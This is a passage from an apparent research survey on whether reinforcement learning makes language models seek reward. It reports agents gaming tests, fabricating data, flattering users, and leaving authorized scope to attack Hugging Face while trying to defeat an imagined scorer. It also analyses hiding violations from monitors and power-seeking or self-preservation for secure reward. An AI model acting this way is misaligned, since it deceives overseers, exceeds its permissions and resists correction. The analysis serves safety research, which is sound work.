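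The late checkpoint broke its promise almost as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards completion. Nearly all the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. If the model had a fixed habit of finishing tasks by any means, the rate would not have fallen to 9%. That low rate is only limited reassurance, though, because it depends on what the model thinks the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made models more honest in general by mentioning honesty so often, because both versions of the early checkpoint broke far fewer promises than it had before.

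### Whether the gap measures what it should

Nobody knows in advance what o3 is aiming for, so the researchers checked the method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the grader, one to flatter users and one to flatter the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time.

They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack rewards. The hacking version of gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The gap changed far less for a hacking version of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the company Moonshot AI, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned hacking less thoroughly.

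The flattering models provide the stronger check because their aim is known, which makes them a direct test of the method. The hackers' result could show either that the method works or that practising hacks makes a model care about graders, and each interpretation partly assumes the other. But the hackers hadn't practised using comprehensions to please anyone, so if they had learned only a few tricks for fooling tests, the gap should have stayed near 33.

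Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding task they tested. They balanced the documents for length, number and tone, but can't rule out some other difference that favoured one party. The o3 that people used also had further training after these checkpoints.

The grader gap is also little evidence of what exactly a reward-seeking model wants. In a reply to comments on *Physics of RL*, Meinke lists several things such a model might have in mind: what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or a number at a particular place in memory. The experiment tests only the first. A model that cares about the grader's opinion might not want to overwrite the number. The gap also doesn't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other goal.

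### An attempt on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 during a course in AI safety research, in which the effect did not appear. Outsiders can make the comparison that Højmark and colleagues made inside OpenAI because Olmo's developers publish checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning with programmed checks.

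Olmo may really be less interested in its grader. It probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, and the early o3 checkpoint also had only a small gap on the promise test.

Alternatively, the method may have missed an interest that was there. In their early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that models could state the implanted fact when asked but often didn't recall it during a task. They changed their training recipe to fix this, but recall stayed low in some environments. A model that never recalls its grader's preferences will have a gap of zero, whatever its aims. Olmo may also have a vaguer concept of "the grader" than o3 does. Højmark and colleagues expect such concepts to become clearer in more capable models.

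A useful control would be to train Olmo to flatter its grader and check whether the gap reveals it. If it did, the negative result would be much stronger evidence. So far, the evidence that the gap grows during ordinary training comes from a single run of one company's model, and the only open attempt to find the same effect failed.

### A toy model of when reward-seeking spreads

If o3 acquired the trait and Olmo didn't, one would like to know what made the difference. *Physics of RL* approaches this with a deliberately simple model. It divides all attempts at a task into those in which the language model reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. Let $p$ be the share of reward-seeking attempts, $s$ their average reward and $\ell$ the average reward of the others. The expected reward is then

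$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

Meinke calls $\ell$ the local skill, because it consists of tricks and habits that work in one environment and may not work elsewhere. The difference $s - \ell$ is the skill gap. Training raises $p$ when the gap is positive and lowers it when the gap is negative, but it also improves both skills, and each improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. If $z$ and $\lambda$ are the log-odds of $p$ and $\ell$, following the gradient of $J$ gives

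$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)(s-\ell), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \alpha\,(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learnability of the local skill, meaning how fast it improves with practice. The reward-seeking skill has a similar equation, with $p$ in place of $1-p$.

Suppose reward-seeking attempts average 0.6 and the others 0.4, but only 1% of attempts are reward-seeking, and $\alpha = 1$. The local skill gets 99% of the practice and reaches 0.6 after about 3.3 units of time. By then the reward-seeking share $p$ has risen from 1% to only 1.003%, and the advantage that was raising it is gone. So in a single environment, reward-seeking can start out clearly better and still lose. It wins if the local skill improves slowly enough, or if the reward-seeking skill improves fast enough to overtake the local skill after falling behind.

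Transfer between environments can change the result. In the extreme case, an increased inclination to think about reward transfers fully from each environment to all the others, while local skills don't transfer at all. With $N$ environments, $z$ then rises $N$ times as fast, while $\lambda$ rises no faster. With the same starting numbers, reward-seeking takes over once $N$ exceeds about 300, or about 3,000 if only 0.1% of attempts are reward-seeking at the start. A trait that starts out ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many environments, so plotting the required number of environments against the trait's starting frequency on logarithmic scales gives a straight line. Meinke's simulations, which also cover environments that differ from one another, produce approximately straight lines too.

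More variety helps reward-seeking only under certain conditions. If the skill gap is negative on average, the same multiplication by $N$ makes reward-seeking disappear faster. Local skills also improve faster if they transfer well. One commenter noted that arithmetic is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with reward. Another suspected that reward-seeking might depend on local skill, since a model that has worked out what the tests check still has to be able to fix the bug. Meinke had made a similar point in a footnote. If practice at the task also improves reward-seeking attempts, but practice at reward-seeking doesn't improve the task skill, reward-seeking should spread more easily than in the simple model.

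Meinke calls some of the assumptions strong and unrealistic, so the figures of 300 and 3,000 are not forecasts. A real model's attempts don't divide neatly into two kinds. The post proposes testing the idea on small language models, where researchers could set the skill gap and the starting share and vary the number of training environments.

Moving the coin around is the standard way to stop an agent from learning to run to the right. If the hypothesis is correct, the same variety could also favour an agent that thinks about what scores points. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, uses the toy model to ask whether a change to training alters what a model does or why it does it, and warns that the effects of trying to change a model's reasons are currently hard to predict.

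### Measuring what training selects for

The toy model starts from assumed skills and transfers. Researchers could instead measure which traits a real training run favours. The simplest calculation of this kind comes from evolutionary biology, where the Price equation relates the spread of a trait to how it varies with reproductive success. With reward in place of offspring, and no change in the trait as it is passed on, it becomes

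$$\Delta p = \frac{\text{Cov}(T, R)}{\mathbb{E}[R]}$$

where $T$ is 1 for attempts that have the trait and 0 for the rest. Suppose 8 of 64 attempts to fix a bug mention the grader, and 6 of those pass, while 10 of the other 56 pass. If attempts multiplied in proportion to their reward, the share mentioning the grader would rise from 8/64, or 12.5%, to 6/16, or 37.5%.

Language models don't learn by copying whole attempts, so this gives only the direction in which training pushes a trait. An update on one task can also change the trait on another. A trait can spread because it accompanies success, even if it doesn't cause it. For example, if a model tends to mention the grader on easy bugs, those mentions will correlate with high scores even if they never help fix anything. Comparing attempts at the same bug, as GRPO does, removes this particular confound.

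Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a fuller framework for this purpose developed with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that people can test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal. The researchers report that the framework held across different reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

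If developers could trace a rise in reward-seeking to particular training environments, they could fix or remove those environments. This would be more precise than training against reward-seeking after it had spread.

### Other goals that fit the training equally well

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the debate has focused too narrowly on reward. Training selects for whatever behaviour leads to reinforcement, and an agent could aim at any of several steps in that process. The article calls all such agents fitness-seekers and describes three types.

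A reward-seeker is usually pictured as a *reward-on-the-episode seeker*, which wants a high total reward for the current episode. According to a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, many people thought o3 was this kind of seeker when they first read its reasoning from late in its capabilities training, and they worried less as a result.

A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the return that reinforces its present action. When a single reward arrives at the end, as in most training of language models, it behaves just like the episode seeker. With several rewards and discounting, the two can differ. Suppose an action lowers reward by 1 now and raises it by 3 two steps later, with a discount factor of 0.5. The episode seeker takes the action because total reward rises by 2, while the return seeker doesn't because the discounted return changes by −1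 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25.

A *deployment influence seeker* wants to keep shaping what the deployed AI does, and will give up reward to do so. For example, a coding agent might find a hack that would earn full marks but expect its developers to discard any version they catch hacking. The episode seeker would use the hack anyway, but the influence seeker would fix the function.

Redwood Research contrasts all three with schemers, which want influence only as a means to some further goal. A schemer has to keep reasoning that good behaviour now will serve that goal later. If training never uses the part of this reasoning that would lead it to stop behaving well, that part may fade, leaving an agent that simply wants to be selected. Redwood Research calls the remaining possibility a kludge, a set of narrower motives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour. Turner's trash-grabbing rule could be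 one of these motives.

The grader gap would not reliably separate influence seekers from episode seekers, because an influence seeker that believes graders decide which models survive has just as much reason to please them. Redwood Research suggests another experiment, the honest test, in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training inside a sealed environment. An episode seeker should set its reward to the maximum, since it doesn't care whether it loses its chance of deployment, but an influence seeker does care and should decline.

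The test works only if the model believes the offer, but the model has good reason to suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train against whatever it does. Training against the result could also teach the model to distrust such offers while wanting reward as much as before, or it could replace the episode seeker with an influence seeker, which would pass the next test.

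## What follows when reward is the only goal

Nobody has shown that any current model wants reward and nothing else. Such an agent is still worth analysing, because many arguments that reinforcement learning could end in disaster start from one. The argument about how it would behave has four premises:

1. The agent takes whichever action it expects to bring the most reward.
2. Nothing else counts for it. Rules, honesty and human correction matter only through their effect on its reward.
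3. The reward depends on what the grader observes, and the grader misses some of what the agent does.
4. In some situations, breaking a rule, lying or evading correction brings more reward than the alternative, even after penalties.

If all four premises are true, the agent will break rules, lie or evade correction in those situations. The third is probably true of every grader used for complicated work. The fourth depends on how likely the grader is to notice. The second is the most doubtful for current models.

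An agent that wants only reward has a reason to resist correction only when the correction would lower its reward. If it earns 0.9 per task through a loophole and would earn 0.4 if its developers closed it, it has a reason to hide the loophole. But if a faulty grader were marking down its good answers, it would have a reason to report the fault. Unlike the robot that locked the door against its designer to protect one particular reward function, an agent that cares only about the amount it receives will accept any new function that gives it as much reward.

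### When breaking a rule pays

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, Metger and Bengio, 2026) analyses an agent that gets positive reward for accomplishing a mission and negative reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Companies now train agents in a similar way.

With invented numbers, suppose success pays 1 and a detected violation costs 3. The agent succeeds 40% of the time if it keeps a rule and 90% of the time if it breaks it. If $d$ is the chance of detection, breaking the rule pays when

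$$0.9 - 3d > 0.4, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad 0.5 > 3d$$

| Chance of detection | Average reward for keeping the rule | Average reward for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

The agent breaks the rule when the chance of detection is below one in six (about 17%), so it breaks the rule at 10% and keeps it at 20%. If the monitor also cancels the reward for success, the threshold falls to about 13%.

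An agent that wants reward could work this out. But training favors breaking the rule even if the agent never thinks about reward, because at 10% detection the attempts that break it score higher on average, and the update makes them more common. This part of the argument therefore doesn't need the second premise.

Baum and colleagues also describe how an agent that cares only about reward comes to treat rules as obstacles to get around, and no longer as evidence of what the developers intended. They call this an instrumental interpretation. Suppose developers tell a coding agent not to edit the test file. An agent that cares what they want can infer that they would also object to its editing the testing tool's configuration. An agent that cares only about reward takes the rule mainly as a hint about what the monitor checks, which makes editing the configuration file more attractive.

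A similar calculation applies to the agent's reasoning, even if no grader reads it. Suppose a model breaks the rule only in attempts where it first persuades itself that the rule doesn't apply. At 10% detection, those attempts average 0.6 reward and the rest average 0.4. The update reinforces everything the model wrote in the higher-reward attempts, including its argument for ignoring the rule, whether or not that argument was sound. Baum and colleagues conclude that reward optimization can favour motivated reasoning, in which an agent interprets the evidence to fit the conclusion it wants.

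Current models sometimes reason this way. In an example from *Trilemma* (2026), two people have each privately refused to work with a third. The agent recognizes that a statement is false, then reasons its way to the view that "it's not a lie". In the coding experiments of *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), models that cheated often redefined which instruction counted. Some called the tests "the source of truth", and others treated a prohibition as a rule for "the normal case". The study compares these to the excuses that two criminologists collected from human offenders in the 1950s. The resemblance also suggests that the habit could come from human writing, since models train on a great many human excuses before they receive any reward. Neither set of examples shows that reinforcement learning produced it.

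### Why a larger penalty is not a complete answer

Developers can set the penalty to any value. Doubling it from 3 to 6 lowers the switching point from a 17% chance of detection to about 8%, and a penalty above 50 would deter the agent even if the chance were only 1%. However, relying on larger penalties has several problems.

The deterrent is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, and the agent can influence that chance. With a penalty of 30 and 10% detection, breaking the rule averages 0.9 − 3 = −2.1. If the agent learns to cut detection to 1%, the average rises to 0.6, the same as with a penalty of 3 and 10% detection. The larger penalty also makes concealment more valuable. Cutting detection from 10% to 1% is worth 0.27 with a penalty of 3, and 2.7 with a penalty of 30. Baum and colleagues warn that more training can therefore make an agent less safe by making it better at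 evading the monitor.

Monitors also raise false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts, a penalty of 30 lowers their average reward from 0.4 to −0.2. The agent would then get more reward by not attempting the task.

*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* points out that a penalty for lying looks the same to the agent as a penalty for getting caught lying, and argues that the agent will end up motivated to avoid getting caught. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) prove that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence survives concealment, agents can't learn of an audit in advance, and penalties can be scaled up. They also prove that no penalty deters every type if an agent loses less by erasing the evidence than it gains from the violation.

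Better monitoring helps, since raising detection from 10% to 20% is enough to make the agent in the example keep the rule. But an average detection rate can hide tasks where detection is too low to deter violations. Suppose the monitor catches 38% of violations on half the tasks and 2% on the other half, for an average of 20%. An agent that can't tell which half a task belongs to keeps the rule, while one that can tell breaks it on the second half. Baum and colleagues describe the result as a cat-and-mouse game in which even one loss for people might be unacceptable. That is right if a single violation could do enormous harm, but it is too strong for most violations, because an imperfect monitor can still be well worth having.

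### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the largest real case for testing this argument. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and submit a hidden string as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Roughly 95% of those were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI hadn't intended to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

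METR and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior, using about 1,300 transcripts that included their private reasoning. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right string for any task without doing the task. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those strings, but the agents had read the paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and disqualify them for using the wrong method. They spent days trying to learn how this imagined check worked and how to get past it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues.

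METR had AI models classify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

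The main reason for around 60% of them was to learn about the scorer, and for roughly 30% it was to find solutions or records. METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, did much of the analysis.

The inequality fits this situation well because an agent with an impossible task could not succeed within the rules, and the instructions specified no penalty worse than failing the task. With no further penalty, any chance of success makes breaking the rules worthwhile, however likely detection is. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the topics in its analysis. Some credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible would have changed this calculation, although too much would teach agents to give up on tasks that are merely hard.

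The agents also treated rules as the argument predicts. Many acknowledged that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." More than 90% of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the attack quickly joined it. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

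They worked hard to defeat a check that the scorer didn't have. Only their beliefs about how OpenAI would score them can explain that effort, so this mistake is perhaps the most telling detail. It is better evidence of reward-seeking than the attack alone, which might have come from a general habit of pushing past obstacles.

The evidence that reward was the agents' *only* goal is much weaker. Some agents ran experiments that were almost certain to ruin their own attempts, to get information for the others. Several of these believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and one reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". They therefore had little to lose by helping, but an agent that wants only its own reward has no reason to help even when it has nothing to lose. Training may have given them a reason, since a researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate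 in certain cases.

A few agents also held back. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea after a fellow agent vetoed it as social engineering. This restraint was inconsistent and odd in the middle of a break-in, but reward alone doesn't obviously explain it.

The agents may also have wanted to know how the scorer worked because they wanted to complete the task, and the scorer determined what counted as complete. The transcripts aren't enough to tell these motives apart. They also come from an unusual group, since only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the message board, and those that did had often started looking for ways to cheat because their task was impossible. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour.

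### From reward to power

None of this gives an agent a reason to want control over people. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that many reward-seekers would be easy to satisfy, because developers can record a high number at almost no expense. Their selfishness may also be useful, since an agent that cares only about reward in its current episode would report misconduct by another copy of itself if that earned it more reward.

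The agent has a reason to seek power because its future reward is uncertain. As long as people control the reward, they might lower it or shut the agent down. So even an agent that already gets the maximum can raise its expected total by making its future reward more secure.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step, and after each step there is a 1% chance that people cut it off for good. Its expected total is 100. If seizing control would reduce that chance to 0.1%, the expected total becomes 1,000. If a failed attempt brings no reward, trying is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 10%. The same calculation gives the agent a reason to preserve itself even if it doesn't value its own existence, because being cut off ends its reward.

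The result depends heavily on the agent's time horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two totals are about 9.2 and 9.9, and the attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least about a 93% chance of success. A bug-fixing agent that is rewarded with a single score at the end of the afternoon has even less to gain. An agent whose episode is a months-long project to advance AI research has more time to act and more reason to secure its position.

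Redwood Research is also somewhat sceptical that wanting reward in one episode would lead directly to taking over the world. But it argues that at some level of capability, force would become the most reliable way to get even a modest reward, because people are unpredictable. Like Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, it assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably win a conflict with people. Current agents are presumably far from being able to do so.

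Such an agent could also cause harm less directly. If it is easy to satisfy, a hostile person or another AI could easily bribe it by promising reward in exchange for help. Its goal might also change during deployment. It is unclear what a model that has learned to seek reward will do when it is deployed where nobody gives any. One copy might settle on a long-term aim and pass it to others through shared notes. Redwood Research describes its analysis as speculative. It considers the most immediate risk to be that such agents do careful work only where someone might check. Safety research is hard to check, so developers could end up relying on work that only looks good.

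### What a very capable agent does with a fixed reward

An agent could also cause a catastrophe without seeking power. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages an energy grid's software. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and for code that passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes increase its reward but also raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Developers could forbid this once they had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such failures to list in advance.

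The proof of a simple case shows why the theorem requires a safe reward to carry so much information. Suppose 1% of all outcomes are safe, and the agent will be able to bring about only a millionth of all outcomes. We can model this by sorting the outcomes at random into a million equal boxes and drawing one box, which holds the outcomes the agent can bring about.

The designers have to write the reward before they know which box the agent will face. The agent knows the box and picks the outcome in it with the highest reward. For its choice to be safe half the time, a safe outcome must have the highest reward in half the boxes, compared with 1% by chance. Raising the rate that far takes at least 2.3 bits of information per box on average. Knowing what is safe in one box doesn't help with the others, so the total is at least the 2.3 million bits given earlier.

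That independence is the strong assumption discussed earlier. Several others matter here:

- **The designers fix the reward in advance.** They can't correct it as they watch the agent work.
- **The agent knows its environment well enough to find the best policy.** An agent that searches less thoroughly may stop at something ordinary and harmless.
- **What people value is unrelated to what the agent can bring about.** This is doubtful for agents of modest ability. The outcomes within their reach mostly resemble the present, which people have long worked to make tolerable. It becomes more plausible as an agent's reach grows.
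- **The reward depends only on the outcome.** Marklund and colleagues call such rewards consequentialist. A reward that also penalizes lying or breaking in, whatever the result, falls outside the theorem. It brings back the earlier problem, though, because the grader has to notice the lie.

The theorem also describes an agent that is maximizing its reward when it acts. Developers usually deploy a model with its weights fixed after training. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model no longer explicitly optimizes an outcome-based objective, and they leave the question of when it is safe to future work. The theorem therefore matters for current models to the extent that they behave as if reward were their goal.

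### Whether reward is ever the only goal

Reward is only one of the things that shape a language model. The model first learns from human writing, which includes accounts of people who keep promises when nobody is watching. Developers also train models towards a particular character, such as one that is honest and refuses to do harm. Either influence could give a model some attachment to a rule for its own sake.

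The inequality can include this. Let $v$ be the amount of reward a model would give up to keep the rule. In the example, it breaks the rule when

$$0.5 > 3d + v$$

An agent that cares only about reward has $v = 0$. At $v = 0.3$, the agent breaks the rule only if detection is below about 7%, and at $v$ above 0.5 it never breaks the rule. But on a harder task, where honest work succeeded 10% of the time instead of 40%, the gain from breaking the rule would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and an agent with $v = 0.6$ would break it when detection was unlikely. So the argument still holds if reward is only one goal among several. Redwood Research thinks much of the risk comes from AIs that are partly reward-seeking and otherwise benign.

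Some evidence suggests that current models pursue more than the score. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* tested seven models on coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. The two Claude models followed the specification, while the other five cheated in 88% of episodes. When the instructions included one sentence stating whether the test or the specification had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the model left the test failing and reported the conflict.

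A model set on passing the tests by any means would have ignored that sentence, but a reward-seeking model might not have, since it could treat the sentence as information about how someone would grade its work. The result is therefore evidence against a fixed habit of passing tests, but weaker evidence about reward-seeking.

Baum and colleagues argue that good behaviour of this kind should not reassure us, because a model that can tell alignment training from task training can learn to respect rules conditionally. Suppose the grader catches nearly every violation in conversations about safety but only 10% of them in long coding tasks. The policy that earns the most reward keeps the rules in the conversations and breaks them in the coding tasks, and neither kind of training corrects it. The model may then explain a rule perfectly when asked and disregard the same rule during an attack. In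 terms of the inequality, $v$ is large in situations that resemble alignment training and close to zero elsewhere. The model that Anthropic trained on hackable environments behaved somewhat like this, since ordinary safety training fixed its behaviour in chat but not in agentic work.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) contains similar cases. When its instructions required it to meet a hospital billing target, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to record more expensive treatments than patients had received. When the instructions only created financial pressure to do well, it rewrote the programs that assign and check billing codes. Qwen3.6-27B reported that patient satisfaction had missed a required target. When it had only an incentive to do well, it made up better scores, and its reasoning contained no mention of a rule against inventing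 data.

The study picked these individual runs as illustrations, and it gives a different explanation. A direct order often makes the conflict between target and rule obvious, so the model notices it and refuses, whereas a model chasing a target may not see the conflict. If so, reminders should work, as the added sentence did in the coding experiments. But if the model respects rules only in certain contexts, a reminder will work only where it makes the situation look like one of those contexts.

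An experiment could separate the possibilities by making a model believe that detection is very unlikely and then comparing two settings:

| What the model values | Setting that resembles alignment training | Long, ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| The rule, everywhere | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| The rule, in familiar contexts | Keeps it | Breaks the rule |

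It is hard to make a model believe that no one is watching. If it recognizes the experiment as a test, it will assume someone is watching, regardless of the prompt. Training the belief into the model with invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, might avoid this problem. The results could also differ between models, since vigji found no sign in Olmo 3 of the reward-seeking that appeared in o3.

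Establishing the cause of the break-in requires other evidence. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models in similar situations and search the training data for similar earlier incidents. It also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. If agents stopped attacking other systems once their training no longer included tasks that rewarded cheating, that would be strong evidence that reward had taught them to attack.

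## Learning the reward from people

An agent whose only goal is its reward does harm mostly where the reward differs from what people want. People find it hard to write down what they want, but they can often recognize it when they see it, and their actions reveal some of it. Several methods therefore infer the reward from people's judgments and actions instead of having a designer write it.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

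Reward modelling, the method behind InstructGPT, starts with people choosing between two answers. Choices are easier to use than marks out of ten, because one person's 7 may be another's 5. To turn the choices into numbers, engineers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

$r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards that the network gives the two answers. If the rewards are equal, the formula predicts an even split. It predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability that the formula gives to the choices people made.

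If three people in four prefer A to B, and three in four prefer B to C, the best fit scores A higher than B by ln 3, or about 1.1, and B higher than C by the same amount. A then scores 2.2 higher than C, so the formula predicts that 90% of people would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them. Because the network takes the text of each answer as input, it can also score answers that no person has seen, which makes it usable as a reward.

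The formula fits a single reward to all raters. If half of them like long answers and half like short ones, the two kinds of answer get about the same reward, which matches no rater's preference. The formula also treats each choice as a sign of quality. When raters choose a confident answer because they can't spot its error, the network learns to give confident errors a high reward.

The result is another proxy reward outside the agent. Optimizing hard against it eventually lowers the true reward, as Gao and colleagues measured.

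### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

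That can happen even if every signal works as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.74 |

When users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry more than half the weight in the reward, training favours flattery. The ratings are still informative, since, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they don't measure whether the user got good advice.

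Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But that trial was a weak check on the new reward, because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to release the update based on the favourable numbers. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

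### Searching a reward model for biases

Developers want to find such preferences before they train anything on them. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search that needs nothing from the reward model except its scores. A language model looks at sample answers with their rewards and suggests features that might raise the score. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove one feature, changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model on average prefers the version with it, while a stronger language model, acting as judge, prefers the version without it. The search then varies the most promising features and tests the variations.

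Wang and colleagues tried this on Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led a standard ranking of reward models. On questions about politics, it tended to give answers a higher reward if they had three spaces between words. The search began with a single typo in one sample answer. It moved on to misspellings and repeated words, which both lowered the reward, and then to extra spaces.

A bias toward fabrication is more worrying. On questions about events that never happened, adding specific false details raised the reward by about 2.5 on average, although the judge preferred the embellished version in only 16% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 2.5 corresponds to a prediction that 92% of people would choose the fabrication.

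A language model trained on these rewards might never learn to use triple spacing, because it would rarely produce any for the reward to reinforce. Language models readily invent details, so the bias toward invented details seems much more likely to matter. The search found confirmed candidates in only 7 of 20 topics, and it can't find a bias that the judge shares.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found that biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. They also found new biases, such as one toward the style of particular models. Their simple correction inside the reward model reduced the biases it targeted without making the rewards worse overall, but other biases were hard to correct this way. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead turns the biases it discovers into extra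 training data, which improved three reward models on tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability. Both methods require a bias to be identified before it can be corrected.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

People can also keep writing reward functions if the agent doesn't take them literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants in the situations she considered. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to avoid grass where it can. She tests her reward on maps of grass and dirt, but the robot then encounters lava. Because Alice never considered lava, her reward has no sensible value for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

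The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the reward she wrote, as a list of weights for the kinds of terrain, and $w^*$ is the list she intended. $\tilde M$ is the training environment. The vector $\phi(\xi)$ gives the number of squares of each terrain on the path $\xi$ that the robot takes when it follows $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ is how good a designer the robot assumes she is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer $w^*$ from $\tilde w$.

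Suppose the training map offers a route over four grass squares and a detour over six dirt squares, and Alice's reward sends the robot on the detour. Each dirt square subtracts 1 from a route's value. The robot considers two possibilities, that each grass square also subtracts 1 or that it subtracts 3. The detour is worse by 2 in the first case and better by 6 in the second. If $\beta = 1$ and Alice chooses between two rewards, one leading to each route, she would pick the one that leads to the detour 12% of the time in the first case and 99.8% in the second. If the robot thought the two cases equally likely beforehand, it should now be about 89% sure that each grass square subtracts 3.

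The agent learns nothing about lava because no path on the training map crosses any. The true weight of lava is therefore multiplied by zero and drops out of the formula, so a designer would be equally likely to write this reward whether they hated lava or loved it.

Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to a lava square having a reward of -10 or +10. On the new map, it can go straight across two dirt squares and two lava squares, or detour across eight dirt squares.

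| Route | If lava costs 10 | If lava is worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −22 | +18 | −2 | −22 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

If the robot maximizes its average reward over the possible reward functions, it still drives through the lava, just as it would if it were certain of the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which is the detour.

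In simulations, the robot reached lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The same reasoning helped against a simple kind of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed during training, but on the new map one read some lava as a target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to a square that both sensors identified as a target. The method worked less well when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. It was then harder for the robot to infer which rewards on the raw readings would explain the behaviour she wanted, and it also had to judge how uncertain to be about those rewards.

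The worst-case rule makes the robot avoid good surprises too. If the strange squares had been gold, the table would be the same, so the robot would still go around them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be better for the robot to ask the designer when it is uncertain.

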